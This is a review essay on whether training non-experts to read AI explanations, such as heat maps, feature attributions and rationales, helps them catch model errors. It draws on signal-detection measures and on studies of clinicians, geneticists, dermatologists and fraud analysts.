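# Does Training Non-Experts to Read Model Explanations Improve Their Oversight?

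## What overseers are shown, what they can be taught and how success is measured

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches its output and steps in when something looks wrong. Governments increasingly require it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk systems because technical safeguards cannot remove every risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate activity that combines monitoring with intervention, and judges it by whether harms become rarer and less severe.

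In everyday oversight, the overseer sees one output at a time and must accept, correct or reject it. For example, a radiologist might review a scan on which software has flagged a bleed, or a bank employee a loan application that software has scored. The output often comes with an explanation, which here means anything presented with it to show why the model (the trained program inside the system) gave that output. Explanations include heat maps, lists of weighted features and paragraphs of prose.

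Designers hope that people who can see the reasons for an output will notice when the reasons are bad. Gaube and colleagues point out that this can happen only if the relevant cue is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. An explanation can make the cue available, but noticing and interpreting it depend on the overseer's skills, which training tries to develop.

### Kinds of explanation

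Suppose a lender uses a model that adds 2 points for every £1,000 of yearly income and subtracts 10 points for every missed payment, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and three missed payments scores 60 − 30 = 30 points and is refused. The model is linear, meaning that each feature i has a weight wᵢ and a value xᵢ, and contributes wᵢ × xᵢ to the total. A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it pushed the output up or down. Here those scores are the contributions themselves, so the attribution shows the model's whole calculation.

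Many displays instead measure each contribution relative to the average case, as wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ). If the average applicant earns £40,000 and has missed one payment, the average score is 70. Income then contributes −20 points and missed payments another −20, which accounts for the gap between the average score of 70 and this applicant's 30. The same income appears as +60 on one display and −20 on the other, and both figures are correct. An overseer who does not know which convention the software follows can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

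Most modern models have no fixed feature weights to read off, so attribution methods estimate them. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear model that gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), adds the features one at a time and averages each feature's effect on the output over every possible order. In his textbook chapter *Shapley Values*, named after the game-theory idea behind SHAP, Christoph Molnar warns that a positive value is often misread to mean that increasing the feature would increase the output. The value describes the feature's contribution relative to a reference set of other cases, so an applicant cannot use it to work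 out what an extra €300 a year would do to a credit score.

A counterfactual explanation does answer that sort of question, by naming a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. In the toy model above, the higher income would also have secured the loan, since 90 − 30 = 60, as would the original income with no missed payments. Wachter and colleagues note that several counterfactuals usually exist and that the smallest change is not always the most useful one to report. They were writing about explanations for the person affected by a decision, who may want to contest it or do better next time. An overseer wants grounds for thinking that the decision is right or wrong.

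An image has far too many features to list, so the usual display is a saliency map, a heat map over the image marking the regions that most affected the model's output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes one of the most widely used ways to make one. A late layer of an image-recognition network holds a stack of grids, each recording where in the picture the network has detected some pattern. Grad-CAM computes how sensitive the score for a given answer, say "dog", is to each grid, weights the grids accordingly, adds them together and keeps only the positive values. The resulting map is coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells for the entire picture in two of the networks the paper describes.

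Saliency maps show which pixels influenced a model's output, but not how the model used them. A map can highlight the diseased part of a lung even when the model misclassifies the disease. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of such maps and found that they sometimes improved people's performance but often had no effect or even made it worse. When people had to classify the images themselves, maps usually helped only where the AI was right, but when they had to judge the AI, for instance by predicting its answers or detecting its biases, maps usually helped only where it was wrong. Oversight involves both tasks, so neither finding applies to it directly.

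Language models have also made written explanations common. A rationale explains a decision in ordinary language, such as "I recommend refusing this loan because of the three missed payments." A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning text that a language model writes before or with its answer. Both are easy to read and need no legend, but that ease may be a hazard. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on the AI system also tended to use its explanations more often, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the system less. The correlation for explanations was small (0.26), and it cannot show whether reading explanations made people rely on the system or people who already relied on it preferred to read them.

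### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to the person reading it. Ribeiro and colleagues describe an explanation that was useful because it was implausible. Their classifier sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from its training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Anyone who saw the explanation could tell that the classifier would fail on posts from elsewhere, which was not apparent from its accuracy.

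The reverse case is more dangerous. Suppose the software refused the applicant because of their postcode but gives missed payments as the reason. An overseer can judge from the text alone whether that reason sounds sensible, but not whether the model actually used it. The same problem applies to a chain of thought, because a language model generates its reasoning text the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the written steps determined the answer.

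Attribution methods have a better, though limited, claim to faithfulness because they start from the model's actual behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues promised "local" fidelity, meaning that the explanation matches the model near the case being explained, but they conceded that a linear approximation may fail even there if the model is very irregular. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting a LIME explanation introduces its own uncertainty, so a clean-looking bar chart may show unreliable estimates.

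People can misread an explanation even when it is completely faithful to the model. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) gave 200 online participants explanations of models simple enough for the explanations to be faithful by construction. Participants judged statements that the explanation supported and statements on which it had no bearing. Feature importance scores and pictures of the model's decision boundary were the easiest to understand, but participants also most readily drew unsupported conclusions from them. Those who over-read an explanation were overconfident about it. A lesson that makes a display easier to follow without covering what the display leaves out may therefore produce more confident mistakes.

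### What training can teach

Courses for overseers have similar names but differ greatly in content. A course could teach how to read the display, for example that −20 beside "income" is a comparison with the average applicant, or that a red patch on a heatmap marks influence on the output, not disease. It could also teach patterns in the task itself, such as which of the lender's applicants tend to default regardless of what the software predicts. This is ordinary professional knowledge that would be useful even without the AI.

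Onboarding is more specific. It teaches people, before they start, where a particular model is reliable and where it is not. For example, they might learn that the model underrates self-employed people because its training data included few of them. This knowledge goes out of date when the vendor replaces the model. AI literacy training covers how AI in general works and fails. It teaches people that models reproduce the flaws in their training data and that fluent prose is no sign of accuracy.

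There is reason to expect different results from these kinds of training. Task patterns and onboarding give the overseer information that distinguishes cases, so that a self-employed applicant gets a second look and a salaried one does not. A general warning that AI makes mistakes applies equally to every output, so it could make people warier of all outputs without helping them find the ones that need scrutiny, unless it also leads them to check more carefully. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) described the benefits of training overseers as inconsistent, and differences in what the training taught may explain some of that inconsistency. Two years later, Gaube and colleagues still list training as a way to help overseers notice and interpret cues, while also calling for knowledge of a model's particular error modes.

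The training people need also depends on what they already know. A hospital consultant may know chest X-rays thoroughly but have no idea how a neural network learns. A machine-learning engineer is in the opposite position, and most volunteers in online experiments have neither kind of knowledge. All three are "non-experts" in some sense. The consultant may mistake a heat map for a clinical finding, which an hour's instruction could correct. The engineer will read the map properly but still be unable to tell whether the tissue under it looks diseased, and no lesson about heat maps will change that. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that organisations typically give the oversight role either to subject experts or to people trained to detect AI failures, a choice that leaves one of the two gaps in place.

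Most research has studied people without task expertise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) identifies 22 studies that used objective metrics to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them recruited novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers. These participants have little at stake and may not try very hard, so their results may not apply to a clinic or a court.

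### Overseers weaker than the system

In the cases so far, somebody could in principle check the output by doing the task, but that becomes harder to assume as AI improves. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* observes that many systems are meant to make better decisions than human experts could, which leaves the experts in an awkward position as supervisors. Methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise AI systems that outperform them are called scalable oversight. These overseers must catch bad answers even though they can neither redo the work nor reliably recognise a good answer. In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues expected that explanations from systems much stronger than people would teach people to make better decisions. Such teaching assumes that the machine is right, which an overseer cannot take for granted. Explanations are one possible aid, and researchers have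 also tried letting the overseer question a model or hear two models debate. Experiments on non-experts are of wider interest because a lay person judging a system that already exceeds lay ability is in a similar position to a future expert judging a system that exceeds everyone's.

### Measuring reliance

Researchers have measured the effects of explanations in several ways that do not show whether people catch errors. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, sorted 97 papers with user studies by whether they measured trust, understanding, usability or the joint performance of person and AI. Explanations tended to make people feel they understood more, but had mixed effects on tested understanding and on joint performance. Trainees' satisfaction and quiz scores are therefore not enough to show that they can oversee an AI system.

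Two kinds of mistake matter for oversight itself. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Their rates are the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts and the share of right outputs that the person rejects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed treating oversight as signal detection, a framework that psychologists use for any task in which people must pick out a signal from noise. It separates discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, from the acceptance threshold, which is how convinced a person must be before accepting an output. The raw rates mix the two together.

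The standard measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. Someone who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of zero, however strict or lenient they are. The usual measure of the threshold, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z-values. A negative c means a general readiness to accept.

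Suppose that an AI produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are right, and that rejecting a wrong output counts as a correct decision.

| Overseer | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72 of 80 (90%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 0.76 | 78 |
| After training that breeds suspicion | 62 of 80 (77.5%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.76 | 72 |
| After training that improves discrimination | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 1.53 | 84 |
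| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | none | 80 |

The suspicious overseer catches ten errors where the untrained one caught six, but is no better at telling good outputs from bad ones (d′ is unchanged). The overseer has become harder to convince (c goes from −0.90 to −0.38) and now rejects 18 good outputs instead of 8, so the number of correct decisions falls from 78 to 72. If a study reported only the overreliance rate, which falls from 70% to 50%, the course would look successful. An overseer with better discrimination catches two more errors than the suspicious one and rejects no additional good outputs.

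The bottom row is the deference baseline, the accuracy reached by accepting every AI output without checking. At 80, it is higher than the accuracy of both the untrained overseer and the suspicious one. As Raees and Papangelis point out, people who simply comply with an accurate system will score well without exercising any judgment, so an accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with this baseline. Yet final accuracy was the most common measure in their sample, appearing in 16 of the 22 studies.

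An untrained overseer who is poor at telling right outputs from wrong ones has very little to gain from adjusting the threshold for rejection when the AI is usually right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the rule for the best threshold, which depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If all mistakes are equally bad and right outputs outnumber wrong ones by four to one, the overseer should reject an output only when the evidence is at least four times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, someone with a d′ of 0.76 who followed this rule perfectly would accept about 99% of the right outputs and 93% of the wrong ones, for a score of roughly 80.4, compared with 80 for accepting everything.

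Which overseer is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In a hospital, accepting an error may do far more damage than taking an unnecessary second look. In the example, the suspicious overseer becomes preferable to the untrained one once accepting an error does more than two and a half times as much harm as rejecting a good output. Suspicion can therefore be worth teaching, as long as it isn't mistaken for skill at telling good outputs from bad ones. The scoring also assumes a yes-or-no task, in which rejecting one answer yields the other. When the overseer must write the correct diagnosis or repair the faulty code, spotting the error is only part of the task.

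Experiments also differ in which cases they count. A person who agrees with the AI may have relied on it or may have reached the same answer alone. To tell these apart, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer first, see the AI's advice and then answer again. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions. It measured overall accuracy and also looked separately at the cases in which the person and the AI at first disagreed, about a third of the total. In these cases, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a strong tendency to stick with one's first answer. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall change in discrimination or in readiness to accept advice when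 people in these datasets also saw explanations, across 16 experimental conditions and some 50,000 further decisions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) interprets the earlier literature more pessimistically, as evidence that explanations make people follow advice more often whether or not it is correct. It also suggests that reliance depends less on the explanation than on whether a person can verify the claim independently, which depends partly on how much effort checking takes.

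AI help can change how much evidence people require without changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had AI help that was set to be right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed reliably between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than those who worked alone, and the shift was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation (0.34 on the c scale, against 0.19 for the recommendation by itself). People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their threshold was no different. The study measured how well people judged the words, not how well they judged the AI's advice, so it bears on oversight only indirectly. Still, the results suggest that task knowledge improves judgment without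 making people's standard of evidence more stable.

The same experiment shows why a training study needs an untrained comparison group. Everyone did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without, and d′ rose from the first batch to the second in every group, including the one that never saw any AI. If Benk and Miller had given everyone a lesson on explanations between the batches and compared only the scores before and after it, the lesson would have looked effective even if it had taught nothing.

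## Hospital clinicians shown a biased model's heat maps

The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical AI software, has called on developers to make a model's logic visible so that clinicians can review it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians could catch bad reasoning that way. In a trial published in JAMA in December 2023, they gave hospital clinicians some predictions from models with a deliberate flaw, and showed half of the clinicians heat maps on which the flaw was visible.

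The participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, who had medical knowledge but were not machine-learning specialists. News reports differ on how many took part. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives 572, but The Hospitalist lists 226 clinicians who saw explanations and 231 who did not, a total of 457. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university, also gives 457, so that is the number of clinicians compared.

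Each clinician read nine vignettes, short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause in each patient. The first two vignettes had no AI input and served as the baseline. The next six included a model's rating for the diseases, and one group also saw a heat map of the X-ray regions behind the rating. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, three vignettes in each series used a systematically biased model. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The remaining vignette included advice from an imaginary colleague.

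Without AI, clinicians' judgments were right 73% of the time. The table shows their accuracy with each kind of help and the percentage-point change from that baseline.

| | AI rating only | AI rating and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost with the biased model, and that difference was not statistically significant. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases their patients did not have, as expected if they followed a model that raised false alarms.

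These figures measure diagnostic accuracy, not acceptance of the AI's output, so they cannot be used to calculate d′. They do allow a rough check on whether heat maps changed clinicians' threshold for accepting the AI's ratings. If heat maps had only made clinicians more willing to accept the ratings, accuracy should have risen with the standard model and fallen further with the biased one. Greater suspicion should have had the opposite effect. Accuracy was slightly higher with heat maps for both models (by 1.5 and 2.2 points), which hints at better discrimination, but the differences are too small to establish it. Averaged over the six AI vignettes, clinicians scored about 71% with heat maps and 69% without, both below the 73% they scored without AI. A product in which half the ratings were this badly biased would be unusual, so these averages do not predict accuracy in a real hospital.

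### Why clinicians did not act on the maps

For patients over 80, the heat maps highlighted features such as low bone density, which is common in old age but is not a sign of pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought the model's flaw was obvious from these heat maps, because they highlighted only areas unrelated to the illness. The team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model.

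However, acting on such a map takes several steps. The clinician must see that the highlighted area is bone, not lung, and must not mistake the colour for a medical finding. The clinician must then guess that the model is using bone as a stand-in for age, and conclude that its pneumonia rating is weak evidence about this patient's lungs. The clinician still has to make the diagnosis, which people in this trial got wrong about a quarter of the time without any AI. Diagnostic accuracy alone does not show which of these steps failed.

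Many participants probably lacked the background for the third step. AuntMinnie reports that 66.7% did not know AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and only 31.6% had used clinical decision support tools before. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gave Malcom and Smith an example of how such a bias arises. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model that learns from their records may treat being female as a sign of low risk. Someone who doesn't know that models can learn such shortcuts has little reason to see a highlighted bone as a warning.

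The format of the explanation is also partly to blame. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem an "interpretability gap". Doctors tend to assume that the model used whatever is medically relevant in a highlighted region, though they cannot be sure. If the region contains nothing relevant, as in the bone-density maps, they have to guess what the model used. Doctors also may not examine explanations more closely when they need to. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, cites an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues (2024) in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

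The trial varied whether clinicians saw explanations but not whether they had been taught to read them, so it leaves open whether ten minutes of teaching about shortcuts and heat maps would have improved the result. A lesson could plausibly supply the missing steps, but general knowledge of AI may not be enough. In a later trial, wrong advice still misled physicians who had received 20 hours of AI training. The participants in the heat-map trial were also young (their median age was 34) and were not imaging specialists, who might have understood the maps better. However, they were answering a web survey, and according to an accompanying editorial, the usual time pressure of clinical work would probably make matters worse.

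### Heat maps in other specialties

Specialists have not gained much from heat maps either. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Ud Din and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. Some neurosurgeons changed their grades after seeing the maps, but 31% of those changes were wrong.

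Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 mammography decisions from 92 radiologists. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details made the radiologists less likely to rely on incorrect AI suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so flaws in a saliency algorithm cannot account for the result.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews another mammography experiment, on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice and neglect evidence against it. Readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. According to Sánchez, the evidence for this kind of harm comes from single or design-limited studies, which do not establish how large or lasting it is. The evidence that accurate AI helps is much stronger. In a Swedish screening trial with almost 106,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection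 from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. Radiologists can evidently benefit a good deal from an accurate system even if they are poor at catching its mistakes.

Experience seems to offer some protection against those mistakes. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of arms and hands, using a model that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Participants gave their own answer, then saw the model's heat map, then its verdict. Students said the heat map changed their mind 23.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. When the model was wrong, its heat maps and verdicts together lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3. However, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, and over 40% of participants viewed the X-rays on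 a phone.

In that experiment, accuracy across all participants on examinations that showed an abnormality fell from about 66% to 58% after they saw the heat map, then rose to 72% after they saw the verdict. Seeing the heat map without a verdict apparently led participants to dismiss abnormalities they had already spotted.

### Geneticists given a tutorial

One imaging experiment did include instruction. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked 31 medical geneticists to identify genetic syndromes from photographs of 18 faces. Everyone first learned how to interpret the model's probabilities and saw a description and a reference picture of each syndrome. The 13 geneticists in the explanation group also received a tutorial on saliency maps and on scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth contributed to the model's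 prediction. The other 18 geneticists saw only the model's predictions. For each syndrome, the researchers picked two photographs that the model classified correctly and one that it misclassified.

Participants diagnosed each face on their own and then again with the AI's help. The net gain from that help is the share of answers that changed from wrong to right minus the share that changed from right to wrong. When the AI was right, the net gain was 14.6 percentage points with explanations and 19.0 without. When it was wrong, there was a net loss of 20.5 points with explanations and 21.3 without. The tutorial and maps together thus gave no detectable protection against wrong predictions.

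The confidence results were more encouraging. On a five-point scale, the explanation group's confidence rose by 0.41 when the AI was right and fell by 0.15 when it was wrong, compared with a rise of 0.30 and a fall of 0.06 in the other group. The geneticists may have sensed a problem with the AI's wrong answers without knowing the correct ones. But the groups were small and the estimates imprecise, and Sümer and colleagues say a larger study would have to confirm the pattern.

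One photograph suggests that some clinicians may have lacked the medical knowledge to make use of the saliency maps. The model mistook a child with Kabuki syndrome for one with 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, to which it assigned a probability of 89.5%. The map highlighted the eyebrows, a clue to the right answer because they can have a characteristic appearance in Kabuki syndrome. An expert on the research team thought that many clinicians might not know this and might have found the highlighting distracting. Learning more about Kabuki syndrome might help them, since knowing how to read a saliency map would not tell them why the eyebrows matter.

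The experiment cannot show whether the tutorial worked, because no group saw the maps without it. The maps may have been useless with or without instruction, or the tutorial may have prevented them from doing harm. Even with the tutorial, two of the 11 people in the explanation group who left comments said they did not know how to use the tools.

### Explanations that a dermatologist can check

A different sort of explanation has produced better results in dermatology. In 2024, Chanda and colleagues built a system that identifies features dermatologists use to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles, such as grey patterns or thick branched lines, and outlines each one on the lesion. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images to train it. The system diagnosed melanoma when it detected at least two melanoma features, so the features it identified determined its diagnosis.

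The researchers had 116 clinicians diagnose images in three phases. Their balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and moles equal weight, was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% when explanations were added, though the last increase was not statistically significant. With explanations, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses still rose by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. They also agreed with the system more often, 79.5% of the time instead of 77.1%. When the system was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, though that increase could be chance. These results look more like a greater willingness to accept the system's diagnoses than a better ability to tell which were correct. The system scored 81% on its test images, which suggests that clinicians would have done better by accepting all its diagnoses.

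A revised version did better. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) found that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. With explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference from 2024. Participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust in every case, and the model was more accurate (86.5% against 81%). The display also showed only the model's most confident explanation, while the earlier one included doubtful features that may have confused people.

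All of these things changed at once, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. The gains in the two studies were 0.9 and 2.8 points, a difference of 1.9. The reported P-values imply a standard error of roughly 1.4 points on that difference, so chance alone may explain it.

The explanations may not account for all of the 2025 gain either. Every dermatologist first saw 16 images with the AI's diagnoses and then, at least two weeks later, the same images with explanations added. Nobody saw the images a second time without explanations. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors rarely remember medical images, but practice at the task could raise scores even if the doctors had forgotten every image. Practice apparently raised scores in Benk and Miller's word puzzles.

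Simple compliance with the AI seems a less likely explanation. In the 753 cases for which the researchers analysed eye movements, dermatologists agreed with the AI 86% of the time without explanations and 87% with them. In both phases, they looked longer at images when they disagreed with it. Showing that they got better at telling the AI's right diagnoses from its wrong ones would require a breakdown of how often they accepted each.

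The most plausible difference is that a dermatologist can check these explanations. "Grey patterns in this corner of the lesion" is a claim about the skin that a dermatologist can confirm or reject, whereas a patch of colour over a bone contains no such claim. Checking the dermatology explanations requires knowledge of dermatology but no training in machine learning. In the 2024 study, the clinicians who examined skin lesions with a dermatoscope most often gained the most from the explanations, while those who rarely did so were less accurate with explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone. The 2025 study found no link with experience, but it measured years in the profession instead of how often people used a dermatoscope.

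Greater faithfulness does not explain the difference between the two studies. In the 2025 version, the network produces the diagnosis and the list of features as separate outputs, so a listed feature need not be a reason for the diagnosis. A dermatologist can verify that the feature is present, but not that the model relied on it. Checking that the feature is present may be enough to catch a wrong diagnosis, but it is not enough to discover that a model uses a shortcut, as in Jabbour's trial.

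Very small studies of prostate scans had similar results. Ten radiologists rated heat maps poorly for locating lesions, and a companion study, also with ten radiologists, found no gain in accuracy. However, seven radiologists who used interactive explanations based on clinical concepts scored lesions more accurately.

### The strength of the wider evidence

Studies in this field typically have small samples. In a review, Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, with a median of ten clinicians each. They rated 31 at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk, partly because they counted any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. The largest of the eight, with 118 participants, tested people without medical expertise. The review does not include Jabbour's trial, which had nearly four times as many participants as that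 study.

Most of the favourable results also concern trust or diagnostic decisions rather than catching errors. Of 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it, which is desirable only if the AI is reliable. Of 34 that measured diagnostic decisions, 23 reported a benefit. Only six explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases that the AI had got wrong. Two of these had positive results, two had negative results, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

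In one of the negative studies, Bergomi and colleagues (2025) deliberately included misclassified cases, and ten clinicians still agreed with the AI 86% of the time. In the other, Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions, and the clinicians' accuracy fell. Both positive results came from systems that made clinicians compare possibilities. Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In *From oracular to judicial* (2025), Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and brought their trust in the AI closer to what was warranted.

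## Fraud analysts and consultants given AI output

Fraud analysts at online retailers, who decide whether card payments are genuine, should be well placed to use explanations. A feature attribution lists facts about the order that they can look up on the same screen, such as the shipping address or the time since the customer's last purchase. Two linked studies tested whether attributions helped professionals review real payments. Neither study taught participants how to read attributions, so the results show how explanations affect experienced staff without instruction.

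### Payments the model was unsure about

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three professional fraud analysts review 1,300 payments to one retailer. The retailer's model had scored each payment for risk, and the sample contained only payments with middling scores, because those are the ones analysts normally review.

The analysts saw only the order details for the first 200 payments. For the next 200, they also saw the model's score. They then reviewed 300 payments with each of three attribution methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which traces a score through the branches of a model built from decision trees. Each attribution listed the six most influential features, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

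| Shown to analysts | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Genuine payments rejected | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

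Half the payments in the sample were fraudulent by design, so a coin toss would have been right 50% of the time. Seeing the score made analysts faster but lowered their accuracy to about 50%. Attributions appeared to recover between half and four-fifths of the lost accuracy, but it stayed below its level with the order details alone. A follow-up paper describes this recovery as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not.

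The comparison has other weaknesses. The score-only stage included only 200 payments, so the accuracy measured there could easily be several points too low by chance. Analysts had also had the most practice by the time they saw attributions. The two attribution methods, LIME and TreeInterpreter, agreed on fewer than a quarter of the features they listed for the same payment. One feature appeared in about 90% of LIME's explanations, and a list that hardly changes from case to case gives an analyst little reason to treat one payment differently from another.

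### A more realistic test with the same analysts

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same retailer and three analysts, but with payments the analysts had not seen. The team, which included some of the original researchers, thought the first test had differed from the analysts' real work in ways that could make its results misleading.

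The most important departure from real work was that half the payments in the sample were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of the payments these analysts normally receive. Analysts used to the real rate will approve most payments, which is sensible at work but looks like poor judgment in that sample. The new study used the real rate, let analysts escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work, and raised the number of payments to 500 per condition. Two placebo conditions showed fake explanations. One listed features at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as whether the amount contained a 4.

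The researchers also measured success in money. They estimated that a missed fraud cost the retailer three times the payment's value, and a wrongly rejected payment cost 0.8 times its value. The 0.8 figure combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing a customer whose future purchases were worth three times the payment (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). The researchers divided the total losses by the revenue that perfect decisions would have produced, including future purchases.

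Accuracy alone would have been a poor measure of performance at the real fraud rate. An analyst who approved every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than participants in any condition of the study. But if fraudulent and genuine payments had similar values, that analyst would have lost about 13% of the possible revenue, more than was lost in any condition.

| Shown to analysts | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Seconds per payment | Escalated |
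|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 | 2.2% |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 | 2.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 | 2.8% |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 | 3.2% |
| With random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 | 1.6% |

This time the score improved accuracy as well as speed. Most of the 28 seconds it saved came from fewer escalations, each of which counted as ten extra minutes. In the first study, accuracy had been 5.5 to 8.7 points higher with attributions than with the score alone, but now the difference ranged from −1.3 to +1.0. Neither accuracy nor revenue differed significantly between the score alone and any attribution method. Real attributions did no better than random ones, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts significantly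 slower.

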